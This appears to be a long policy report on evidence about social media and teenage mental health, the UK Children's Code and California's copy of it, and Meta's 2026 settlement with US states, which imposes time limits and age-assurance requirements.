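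Project Mercury probably added little to the science. Published trials had already found that people felt better after a break from Facebook, and a one-week study could at most have supported that finding. Outsiders lost more by not seeing the surveys of teenagers on Instagram, because they had nothing comparable. What Meta knew and what it told Congress became central to the lawsuits against the company.

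### Two official verdicts in 2023

In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory on social media and young people's mental health. He said the evidence did not show that social media was sufficiently safe for children, and he warned of a "profound risk" of harm. He cited studies in which heavy use predicted double the risk of depression, as well as the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges. A post on a statistics blog, *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), objected that the version of Facebook in that study had no content feed and no general photo sharing.

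In December a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, which advises the US government, concluded, more cautiously, that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health at the population level. Zuckerberg cited the report before the Senate in the company's defence.

The two conclusions are compatible, and neither Murthy nor the committee said that social media was safe. Haidt and Rausch separate the question of whether a product is safe for the teenagers who use it now from the question of whether it caused the rise in mental illness across whole countries in the 2010s. Murthy was mainly answering the first question, and he put the burden of proof on the product. The committee was addressing the second, and it put the burden on those who claimed that social media had caused the rise.

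Where the burden of proof should lie depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Haidt and Rausch argue that wrongly restricting social media would do little harm, since children would only have to wait a few years for an account, while wrongly permitting it could harm millions. This understates the harm of restriction. In the Pew survey they cite, 52% of teenagers said that what they see on social media makes them feel more accepted or supported in hard times, and 74% said it keeps them connected to their friends' lives. Haidt and Rausch reply that teenagers would also report benefits from alcohol. This is a fair warning against relying on testimonials, but anyone considering a restriction still has to take into account what users would lose.

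### New studies in 2025 and 2026

A pooled analysis of 32 trials, published in 2025, found that restricting social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations (SD) and anxiety by 0.28 SD. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson had earlier pooled 27 studies and found an average effect of 0.088 SD, with a confidence interval that included zero. Critics who reanalysed Ferguson's data found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, perhaps because of something like withdrawal, while longer breaks helped.

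Time limits have worked less well in the newest trials. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada, with more than 870 young adults. In the first three, researchers told some participants to spend no more than 30 minutes a day on their top three social apps and checked the phones' usage records. Mental health did not improve. Most people broke the limit, and those assigned to it cut their daily use by only about 12 to 29 minutes from a starting level of nearly three hours. The experiments are good evidence that telling people to cut down does not work, but because participants cut down so little, they provide little evidence about the effects of doing so. In an earlier trial, depression and anxiety fell among 220 distressed people aged 17 to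 25 who were told to keep to an hour a day for three weeks.

Two studies that followed people over time appeared in late 2026. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) reports on 2,358 Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media several times a day and had depression, anxiety, distress and poor sleep. Of those who cut back to once a day or less, 57% no longer had all four problems after two years, compared with 49% of those who did not cut back. Some may have cut back because they were already recovering. The other study tracked more than 11,000 American adolescents for five years. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) reports that compulsive use and depressive symptoms reinforced each other in mid-adolescence, particularly among girls, but that there was no such cycle between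 compulsive use and anxiety.

Most natural experiments with fast internet suggest that it does harm. Haidt and Rausch describe studies in Germany, Italy, Spain, England and the United States in which young people's mental health worsened after broadband arrived, often with larger effects on girls. One American study of the years 2000 to 2008 found the opposite, and its researchers credited the better local economy that broadband brought. Broadband gives people access to much more than social media, so these studies can show that something online did harm, but not that Instagram was the cause.

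### Why the answers came so late

The average effect of Instagram can be small even if it hurts some users a lot. Suppose that leaving Instagram would make one user in ten happier by 0.6 SD and do nothing for the other nine. The average gain would be 0.06 SD, the same as if all ten had gained 0.06 SD. But a gain of 0.6 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 73rd percentile of happiness.

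Detecting small average effects also requires very large trials. By the usual statistical standards, a simple trial needs about 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD. With 150 people, it can reliably detect only effects of about 0.46 SD or more. Most trials that small will therefore miss an effect of 0.06 SD, and those that detect it will tend to exaggerate it. Identifying who is vulnerable takes even more people. In the 2020 trial, quitting helped most among people who felt worst at the start, but the much larger 2025 trial showed no such difference.

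Independent researchers could not run trials of that size alone. For the 2025 study, Meta placed invitations in the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users, switched off participants' accounts and recorded who logged back in. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Even so, the results of the autumn 2020 experiment did not come out until April 2025. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, thinks such a collaboration will not happen again, because Meta has changed so much since the project began in 2018.

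Researchers without such an agreement fared worse. Meta launched a data-sharing project in 2018 that yielded little usable information, some of it flawed, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). The company also disabled the accounts of some researchers who were trying to collect their own data. Cayce Savage, a former Meta researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) in written answers that the company's lawyers had also prevented her from doing original research on harm to children using its virtual reality headsets. The Shorenstein Center matched findings from leaked internal studies to the gaps in evidence that the Surgeon General had listed, which suggests that Meta already had information on questions outsiders were still asking.

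The products also changed faster than researchers could study them. By the time the college study came out in 2022, Facebook had added a news feed and grown its user base more than 100-fold. Students in the time-limit trials of 2018 and 2021 had averaged about an hour a day on social media before cutting back, roughly a third of what Bradley and Howard's participants were spending in late 2022. Meta also altered its feed during the 2020 election research. In a 2024 letter to Science, Bagchi and colleagues argued that these changes affected how readers should interpret a related experiment.

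Wide adoption made the research harder by removing the non-users whom researchers could compare with users. The share of American adults on social media rose from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression*. Researchers cannot now repeat the college study because there is no longer a large group of students without access to a social network.

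### What researchers still dispute

The largest gap in the evidence is the effect on teenagers under 18. The large deactivation trials enrolled only adults, and the college study covered undergraduates. Younger teenagers may be more sensitive, as Haidt and Rausch believe, but the evidence on them comes mainly from correlational studies and studies of broadband access.

Researchers also disagree about whether trials on individuals miss the main harm. A person who quits alone may lose touch with friends who stay. In a 2023 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. But the average student was willing to pay to have most of their fellow students quit along with them. If social media harms a whole group by replacing the time its members spend together, paying scattered individuals to leave will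 not reveal that. The college study captures group effects, which may be one reason its estimate is larger than the 2025 trial's.

Sceptics still doubt that social media has much effect on teenagers' mental health. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health*, writes that time on social media has "basically zero" power to predict young people's mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) presents two January studies as further proof that the alarm is unfounded. The 2025 trial found a real benefit from quitting, which Ferguson's position does not predict, but the benefit was much smaller than the one Haidt and Rausch use in their estimates.

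Direct harms such as sexual harassment, blackmail and bullying are far less disputed. Instagram could measure some of them by asking its users, without running a trial. Arturo Béjar, who worked on safety at Instagram, led an internal survey of more than 200,000 users that became public in 2023. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the previous week, and 28% said they had seen bullying.

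## The UK children's design code and its Californian copy

The Age Appropriate Design Code, better known as the Children's Code, is a set of 15 standards for online services that people under 18 in the UK are likely to use. It was the first design code, a legal standard for how companies must build and set up a service for children rather than for what content it may carry. It used data law to change the product itself, starting with its default settings, whereas COPPA governed the collection of children's data and little else about the product.

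Section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, to write the code. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords who chairs the children's rights charity 5Rights, had campaigned for it, and it entered the bill as a late amendment. The ICO had little warning and started from first principles, according to its *Children's code evaluation* (2023). The code came into force on 2 September 2020, and companies had a year to prepare. From 2 September 2021 the ICO took it into account when judging whether a service had complied with data protection law.

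Nobody had shown by then that any platform made children under 18 depressed. Parliament could act without such evidence because it was regulating the use of children's data.

The code explains how general data protection law applies to children and creates no new offences. A company that ignores the code will struggle to show that it has obeyed the law. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

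### What the standards require

The first standard makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration in the design of a service, a principle that comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Several other standards allow exceptions for a compelling reason, but the reason has to take the child's interests into account, so higher advertising revenue would not qualify.

Standard 7 requires "high privacy" settings by default. When a 14-year-old joins a photo app, strangers should not be able to see her profile unless she chooses to open it. Other standards require the app to turn off location tracking by default, along with features that rely on profiling, which means using data about a person to predict what she will like or do. Defaults matter because few people seem to change them. Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, cites some evidence for this in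 *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024), though not from children.

Standard 13 bars companies from using design tricks, such as a bright "Allow" button beside a faint "Not now", to get children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings. It does not forbid notifications that nudge a child to come back to the app. Standard 5 comes closer to covering engagement-based design, because it bars companies from using children's data in ways that have been shown to harm their wellbeing. But because the harm must have been shown, the ICO would need evidence that a particular use of data does harm, which is the same problem that held up research on Instagram.

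The code also covers far more services than COPPA. It protects everyone under 18 and applies to any service children are likely to use, even if it was not built for them. In September 2022 the ICO confirmed that this could include adults-only sites.

Standard 3 lets companies either establish users' ages with a degree of certainty that suits the risk or apply the code's protections to everybody. COPPA gives a general-audience company a reason not to ask users' ages, but under the British code a company that doesn't know which users are children has to treat adults as children, at least in its privacy settings. Poki, a free games site with more than 60 million users, chose to apply the protections to everybody in the UK. It restricted cookies, stopped precise location tracking and replaced advertising based on profiles with advertising based on the page.

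### What the platforms changed

Several of the largest platforms announced new protections for teenagers in the months before the deadline.

- TikTok made the accounts of users under 16 private by default in January 2021.
- Instagram began in July to put new users under 16 into private accounts, or under 18 in some countries. Its parent company also stopped advertisers from targeting under-18s by their interests, leaving only age, gender and location.
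- YouTube announced in August that it would switch off autoplay by default for users aged 13 to 17 and switch on reminders to take a break and go to bed.
- Google stopped under-18s from turning on location history, and let them or their parents ask for their images to be removed from its search results.

YouTube's changes had more to do with how long teenagers watch than with privacy in the ordinary sense.

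Wood searched the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, along with press reports, for changes meant to protect children between 2017 and early 2024. He found 128, of which Meta made 61, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11. The busiest year was 2021, with 42. Of the 128 changes, 63 altered a default or built a protection into the product. Only 12 of these came before 2021, and 25 came during that year. The companies announced 21 of those 25 in the summer or early autumn.

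The count treats minor and major changes alike and includes only those that companies chose to publicise. Wood asked 50 companies what they had changed and why, and eight replied. He had worked for the regulator that wrote the code, and 5Rights jointly runs the research centre that published his study. These ties matter little for a list of dated announcements, which anyone can check, but they are a reason to look carefully at his conclusion that the code drove the changes.

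The ICO's evaluation covers a wider range of businesses. In early 2021, 37% of surveyed providers said they had recently made changes because of the code. The share rose to 41% in the next survey and fell to 27% in late 2022. By then many had made the easy changes and put off harder ones, such as age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age). Some told interviewers they felt no urgency because the ICO had not punished anyone. Businesses also understood the code poorly. Fewer than 1% picked out the two true statements about it from a list of seven.

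### Did the code cause the changes?

None of the announcements Wood collected gave the code as a reason. Five mentioned a law. Four cited the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a broad law on online platforms, and one cited an EU directive on audiovisual media. The companies presented almost everything as their own initiative. Wood suspects they see no advantage in crediting regulation, since praising one law might encourage more.

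Many of the changes also applied outside the UK. A global company may find it cheaper to build one version of a product than two, so a British rule can change an app in Brazil. But a worldwide change could equally have come from pressure elsewhere. When a change is worldwide, researchers also cannot compare British teenagers who have the new defaults with similar teenagers who don't. Wood adds that companies often did not say which countries a change covered.

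Platforms also faced many other pressures. Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many American platforms for the EU, published its own principles for children's data in 2021 and later fined TikTok €345 million, partly for making children's accounts public by default. The ICO's evaluation mentions European enforcement and the political reaction to Frances Haugen's disclosures about Instagram, and concludes that nobody can know how much of the change was due to the code. However, Haugen's disclosures can't explain the new defaults that Instagram and YouTube announced in the summer of 2021, because her documents became public only in September.

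The code was probably the main cause of the 2021 changes, judging by their timing and content. Companies that had mostly offered optional tools switched to changing default settings just before the code's deadline for high-privacy defaults, and several of the new settings closely match particular standards in the code. Poki is stronger evidence, since it changed its site only in the UK, after eight months of discussions with 5Rights about the code. In the ICO's late 2022 survey, 29% of providers that knew of the code said they had spent money because of it, and most of them attributed all or most of that cost to the code. Later changes are harder to attribute because the DSA bans advertising to children based on profiling, and by the time Wood finished his study, all four big companies had announced that they would comply.

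Wood's second study covers 2024 to 2026 and records 108 changes across 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots. At Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat, tools that someone has to switch on, chiefly parental controls, had replaced defaults as the largest category, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). Unlike defaults, these tools only help if a parent finds them, understands them and turns them on. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, thinks the big companies are moving towards measures that are easy to announce and hard to verify. She also considers a more innocent explanation, that these companies had already changed their most important defaults. The smaller and newer platforms were still adding protections by default, especially age checks.

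### Effects on children

No study has measured whether the code made children happier or healthier, or reduced their time online. For its evaluation, the ICO surveyed businesses, teachers, parents and children about what they knew and did. About a fifth of children had heard of the code. Only one parent in five knew something about it, and 87% of those parents said it had affected how they let their children use online services. Half of all parents had helped a child get round an age restriction.

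The ICO has since started counting the children its work reaches. In August 2026 it said that improvements by platforms had affected close to 5 million child users since April 2024, according to MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026). This figure measures how many children use products that changed. It includes a child whose location sharing became more private, whether or not she noticed or benefited.

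Survey figures on evasion suggest that the benefits are smaller than the product changes imply. In an ICO survey of more than 4,000 children and their parents, 52% of children said they would try to bypass an age check, and 41% had tried to get round parental monitoring (MLex's *Over half of children would bypass age checks* (2026)). A teenager who convinces an app that she is an adult gets the adult default settings. *Children's online experiences research report* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, covers children's experiences before and after new duties took effect, but those duties come from the Online Safety Act of 2023, not the children's code, and the Act deals mainly with illegal and harmful content.

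Companies could estimate a default's effect better from their own records. If YouTube turns autoplay off for people who join at 17 and leaves it on for those who join at 18, comparing the two groups' viewing would give a fair estimate, because the groups differ little in other ways. Wood had no access to such data, and he asks Parliament to require companies to share data with researchers, as the DSA does for the largest platforms.

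### Enforcement

The largest early penalty came in April 2023, when the ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million for using the data of children under 13 without their parents' consent. The ICO estimated that up to 1.4 million of them had used the app in 2020. According to Digital Watch's *UK watchdog hits TikTok with £12.7m fine for mishandling children's data*, the breaches ran from May 2018 to July 2020. The code was not yet in force, so the fine was not really a test of it.

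TikTok appealed, arguing that the ICO had no power to impose the fine because the law restricts penalties over data used for "special purposes" such as journalism and art. The Upper Tribunal rejected this argument in August 2026 (Monckton Chambers' *Information Commissioner secures significant victory against TikTok* (2026)), and TikTok dropped the rest of its appeal the next month (The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026)). The penalty became final more than six years after the breaches ended.

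The first fines for conduct after the deadline appear to be two issued in February 2026. One, of £247,590, went to MediaLab, the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, for failures that lasted from September 2021 to September 2025. Imgur had blocked British users before the fine, about three weeks after the ICO gave notice that it intended to fine the company, according to Mondaq's *The ICO steps up on protecting children online*. The block protects British children from Imgur's data practices but also keeps British adults off the site.

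The ICO's other fine, of £14.47 million, went to Reddit, the discussion site. Reddit's terms banned children under 13, but it had no robust way of checking ages and had not properly assessed the risks to children before January 2025. Reddit appealed in April and withdrew the appeal in December 2026, saying it still disagreed with the decision (Smalley (2026), in *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*).

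Both 2026 cases concerned age checks and missing risk assessments. The ICO has not fined a platform for nudging or for the defaults it gives teenagers. It has tended to handle those issues by persuasion, and in 2024 it found that most of the social media and video platforms it reviewed already made children's profiles private by default (ICO's *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2024)). In December 2025, a dispute over whether TikTok had to hand over information was still delaying an investigation of how it uses teenagers' data to recommend videos, the issue closest to engagement-based design (ICO's *Children's code strategy progress update* (2025)).

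The ICO has also applied existing data protection law to a chatbot. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary notice against Snap over My AI, a general assistant built into Snapchat, after provisionally finding that the company had not adequately assessed the risks to several million British users, some of them aged 13 to 17. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in 2024 without a penalty. The ICO acted within months of My AI's launch, which would have been impossible if it had needed a new statute.

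It is less clear how far the code would constrain an AI companion. A companion that remembers a child's worries is using personal data, so the code would apply if children were likely to use the companion. A strict reading of the profiling standard might require the company to leave some of that memory off by default. But Posos Devrani points out that the ICO has not updated the code for AI systems. A companion could also be manipulative without misusing data.

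### California's version

California's legislature unanimously passed its own Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2022. The law copied the British code's most distinctive features. It covers services that people under 18 are likely to use, requires high-privacy defaults, and makes companies either estimate users' ages or give everyone children's privacy protections. It also restricts harmful uses of children's data and bans "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make.

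The two codes had very different legal settings. The British code interprets a general law, and a specialist regulator can explain it, negotiate, and accept a good reason for departing from it. California wrote its standards directly into a statute, with penalties of up to $7,500 per child for intentional violations. It also expanded the risk assessment, requiring companies to state in writing whether their design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content and to make a plan to reduce the risk. American courts can strike down a law that violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

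NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued before the law took effect. It argued that the law violated the First Amendment, interfered with commerce between states and conflicted with COPPA, according to Privacy World's *The Future of the CA Age Appropriate Design Code Act* (2026). In September 2023 Judge Beth Labson Freeman issued a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the state from enforcing a law while a case continues.

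The case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, has gone twice to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In August 2024 the court agreed that the risk assessment was probably unconstitutional. The government generally may not compel people to express an opinion, and the assessment required companies to give one on whether their content might harm children. The duty to reduce the risk added to the problem, because the easiest way to comply would be to remove lawful material. NetChoice described this as turning companies into "roving censors". The American Civil Liberties Union, which also opposed these provisions, drew attention in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* to the other half of the ruling, that privacy rules that don't depend on content are often constitutional. The judges therefore sent the rest of the law back to the lower court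 for closer examination.

Judge Freeman then blocked the whole law a second time, and on 12 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned large parts of that order. The court let the state's definition of covered services and the age estimation rule stand for now, as Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains. It also unblocked most of the default privacy requirements, according to Holland & Knight (2026). It kept the restrictions on data use and the ban on dark patterns blocked.

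The revived provisions survived mainly because NetChoice brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law in all its applications instead of one company's situation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a facial challenger must address the full range of a law's applications and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. NetChoice had argued that deciding whether children are likely to use a service means judging its content. That may be true of some services, but a company can also find out from its own audience figures. EPIC, a privacy group that welcomed the ruling, quotes the judges' reminder that facial challengers "must clear a high bar" in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026). The Ninth Circuit did not declare age estimation constitutional, and a single company with good evidence could still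 defeat it.

The court blocked these provisions because they were probably too vague. The law forbids a company to use a child's data in ways the company has reason to know are "materially detrimental" to the child's health or wellbeing, and the ban on dark patterns uses the same phrase. Research on Instagram conflicts, so a company could not easily tell from it which features meet that description. Courts are especially wary of vague laws that affect speech, because a cautious company will suppress more speech than the law requires.

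This separates the British model's specific requirements from its general duties. If profiles must start as private, an engineer knows exactly what to build and an inspector can check it quickly. A general duty not to harm children adapts better to new products but needs a regulator to explain what it means. The British code can contain both because the ICO issues guidance and because no British court can strike down an Act of Parliament on free speech grounds. In the United States the general duties have fared much worse, and Holland & Knight warn that the wording the court rejected also appears in other states' design codes.

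The case is now back with Judge Freeman. Holland & Knight note that California agreed to pause enforcement temporarily the last time NetChoice renewed its challenge, so even the revived parts may not apply for some time. More than four years after the governor signed the law, there are no effects to measure.

A narrower Californian law has fared better in court. The Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act bars companies from giving children feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents. The Ninth Circuit upheld most of it in September 2025, but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from children by default because it found that the rule singled out particular content. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026) reads the two sets of rulings together as a guide for legislators. She is a lawyer for Common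 Sense Media and filed a brief supporting the design code.

In August 2026 a federal judge again refused to block California's feed restrictions and told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms that predict what a user will find interesting are not protected speech (Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). If that view holds, states can regulate how a platform selects posts for a child. The same reasoning may help states less with chatbots, which write the words themselves and whose makers have raised their own free speech objections.

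## The American lawsuits and Meta's 2026 settlement

The lawsuits against Meta relied on existing law. Families, school districts and state attorneys general sued under general rules on negligence and consumer protection, and the states added claims under COPPA. In August 2026 the litigation led to a court order limiting how long and how late teenagers can use Instagram and Facebook. Congress had never passed such limits.

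### Suing over the design instead of the posts

The plaintiffs argued that Meta had built a defective product. They claimed that endless feeds, like counts and well-timed notifications kept children using the apps compulsively, and that Meta could have offered a safer version. They also argued that Meta had deceived the public about the risks, a claim that depends less on the science. If a state can show that Meta reassured parents while its own staff were reporting problems, it does not have to establish what Instagram does to the average teenager.

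Platforms' usual defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post on it. If a girl sees a post promoting starvation diets and her parents sue Instagram over it, Section 230 normally blocks the lawsuit.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) gave plaintiffs a way around Section 230, which generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Snapchat offered a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo, and parents sued after their sons died in a high-speed crash. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the parents were suing over a tool Snap had built, not over anything a user had posted.

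Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal social media cases in Oakland, California, applied that distinction feature by feature in November 2023. She let families pursue claims about weak parental controls, poor age checks, filters that alter faces and the lack of tools for users to limit their own use. She ruled that Section 230 blocked claims about the endless feed, recommendation algorithms and the failure to set default time limits or block use at night, because fixing those would mean publishing less of what other users post. In 2024 she narrowed the states' design claims on similar grounds but let their deception claims proceed, because Meta's statements about safety were its own speech.

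Platforms argue that design can't be separated from content, because an endless feed holds attention only if it contains something worth watching. Feeds do depend on content, but the company still chooses whether the feed ever stops. Section 230 may protect chatbot companies less in the lawsuits over companion apps, because their products write the words themselves.

### From the complaint to the trials

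A group of attorneys general began investigating Meta after the Wall Street Journal's 2021 stories about Instagram. On 24 October 2023 the states sued in federal court. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) summarises their complaint as alleging that Meta had used its technology to "entice, engage, and ultimately ensnare youth and teens". Nine attorneys general filed cases in their own states, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

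Two other cases reached juries first, in March 2026. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube, negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. iDrop News' *The Cost of a Like* (2026) describes this verdict and one in New Mexico the same month as the first against major social media companies. The Los Angeles jury only had to decide whether the apps were probably a substantial factor in one person's illness, whereas researchers had been trying to find out how such apps affect teenagers in general.

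The New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for hiding how much its apps harmed users' mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. In August a judge added $567 million for a programme to address the youth mental health crisis. The $567 million order rested on public nuisance, a legal claim that someone has damaged a right the whole community shares, such as public health (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*). States have long used this claim against polluters, and the judge compared Meta's platforms to factories (ABC News, 2026, *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta*).

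New Mexico won a far larger sum in October, in a separate case about privacy, misinformation and hate speech on Facebook. Jurors had found 43,899,720 violations of the state's consumer protection law, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. The maximum total was about $219 billion, but the judge cut it to $25 billion. According to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026), the debt grows by 15% a year until Meta pays.

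The states' case came closer to trial in June 2026, when Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss it. She found that a jury would have to decide whether Meta had deceived the public, designed its platforms harmfully and known about its under-13 users. She also ruled that if COPPA applied, Meta had not met the law's notice and consent requirements, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Four states, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went to trial on 18 August in a bellwether, a test case meant to guide the rest. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the court expected the trial to last through October. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying on 25 August and defended the company's record on child safety. Meta settled the next day, after more than two years of negotiation.

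### What Meta has to change

The judge entered the settlement as a consent judgment, which makes the parties' agreement a court order. The federal judgment covers 27 attorneys general, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). Each of the other settling governments needs its own judgment before it receives any of the yearly payments. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) goes through the text, which took effect on 27 August.

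Unless a parent agrees otherwise, a teenager gets two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook combined, and the apps then lock until midnight. Messaging, settings and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the limit. A teenager who reaches the limit can still watch one of these longer videos, but Meta may not suggest it or steer her towards messaging or another of its apps. All her accounts share one allowance, and Meta must use device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to find accounts she has not linked. A parent who loosens the limit must choose how long the change lasts, from one day to indefinitely.

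Meta must also block teenagers from the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., except for messaging and settings. It must switch off push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and mute them on school days from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m., with exceptions such as security alerts.

Before a teenager reaches the limit, the apps must interrupt them at 60 and 90 minutes of daily use and show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use. These interruptions must become longer or more prominent over time. Young adults in trials have varied in how well they kept to a voluntary limit. A limit that the app enforces does not depend on a teenager's willpower, but it does not restrict the time they then spend on other apps.

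The order also aims to reduce how much teenagers compare themselves with others. Meta must hide like counts from teenagers by default, on their own posts and everyone else's, and only a supervising parent can restore them. The evidence for hiding likes is weak, since employees told Mark Zuckerberg that Meta's own test of it had not changed overall wellbeing. Meta must also stop teenagers from using filters that reshape a face in ways only surgery or extreme make-up could. Cartoon effects and ordinary make-up filters are still allowed, so someone will have to decide which filters in between are acceptable.

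The feed rules are less strict. Meta must let teenagers choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow. It has to offer this choice soon after identifying a new teenage account and every 90 days after that, without favouring either option. The personalised feed remains the default, and if teenagers leave settings alone as often as other people seem to, few will switch. Parents who use Meta's supervision tools can impose the chronological feed and keep autoplay off.

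### Error ceilings for age checks

All these protections depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager. Within a year, it must apply at least one method of age assurance to every user the agreement covers in the settling states, and accredited outside testers must check each method annually. The agreement limits the share of teenagers that a method may misclassify as adults.

| Method | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
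|---|---|---|
| Bought from another company, within one year | 3% | 10% |
| Built by Meta, within one year | 7% | 14% |
| Built by Meta, within two years | 5% | 10% |

At the first ceiling, up to 100 of every 1,000 users aged 16 or 17 could still get adult settings. A teenager could also try again after failing, so Meta has to limit attempts to three per method in a day, four in a month and six in two years. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of error, nearly half of those who tried six times would get through. The true figure should be lower, because a system that judges a face correctly once will usually do so again.

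If a new user claims to be an adult and Meta has not assessed their age after 14 days, it must treat them as a teenager. It must do the same with anyone who behaves like a teenager and then refuses a further age check. These rules reverse COPPA's incentive not to ask users their age, because adults whose ages Meta left unknown would spend less time on the apps.

Meta has to build a model to detect children under 13, set its own target for removing their accounts, and explain any failure to meet it. When it removes a child's account, it must check the child's friends for other children under 13.

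### The auditor and the ten-year term

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems, records and staff, except for legally privileged material. According to JURIST, the auditor will report to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general and publish summaries. Meta must supply figures on how well it detects duplicate accounts and how the pauses perform among teenagers who average at least 60 or 90 minutes a day. Outside researchers have rarely had such data, but the figures measure app use and would not by themselves show whether anyone is happier. Private individuals cannot sue Meta for breaching the agreement.

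Most of the obligations last ten years, but the two-hour limit and the midnight block last only five. The five years start on the compliance date or the day Meta has introduced both, whichever comes first. The two restrictions last the full ten years only if Meta's rivals adopt similar limits. Otherwise, if Meta introduces them in February 2027, they will lapse in early 2032, before a child who is six today turns 13.

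### What depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat

The agreement calls this condition industry-wide adoption. It requires Snap, TikTok and YouTube all to be subject to equivalent limits in the state concerned. A company can become subject to them by signing a binding commitment, by coming under a federal or state law, or by adopting the limits voluntarily and having an independent auditor certify them. All three must also meet age assurance rules at least as strict as Meta's and accept outside audits for at least five years.

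If that happens, Meta's daily limit would fall to 60 minutes per app, still with a total limit of two hours, and the night block would expand to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. A teenager who uses only Instagram would have their daily allowance cut in half.

Part of the money depends on the same condition and a second one. Each of the three companies with annual profits above $10 billion must owe the state at least as much as Meta's conditional payments to that state, or the same must hold across a group of settling states. A law that imposed time limits on every platform could therefore bring the stricter limits into effect without releasing any of this money. If a state never meets the conditions, Meta keeps that state's share.

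The payments under the main agreement add up as follows.

| Payment | Guaranteed | Depends on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Ten yearly instalments | $11.66 billion | $5.02 billion |
| Older complaints about sharing Facebook users' data | $0.46 billion | none |
| States' investigation and legal costs | $0.08 billion | none |
| Total | $12.19 billion | $5.02 billion |

Meta can pay at most about $17.2 billion under this agreement. New Jersey's figure of $17.1 billion, with a minimum of $12.1 billion, matches the table excluding legal costs. The $18 billion in Meta's announcement and many headlines includes a separate deal with Texas for more than $1 billion, as JURIST explains. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) also adds the two agreements to reach about $18 billion. Nearly half a billion dollars of the total is unrelated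 to children's use of the apps.

Meta can afford the payments. It sold $59.36 billion of advertising in the second quarter of 2026, so each guaranteed yearly instalment of about $1.17 billion equals less than two days' sales. The product changes could cost it more if teenagers spend less time on its apps and continue to do so as adults. The agreement lists possible uses for the money, such as crisis lines, after-school programmes and phone-free schools, but does not require the states to fund any of them.

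### Where AI chatbots stand

The parties allowed for a new app becoming as popular as TikTok. If a product meets the agreement's definition of a new social media platform, its owner must also adopt the limits before industry-wide adoption can occur. For four consecutive months, the product must have let American teenagers post and view each other's videos and images and respond with comments, likes or subscriptions. Its main purpose must be entertainment, social connection or discovering content, and it must compete for the same hours of teenagers' time. It must also have at least 5 million teenage users a month in the United States who spend an average of at least 30 minutes a day on it.

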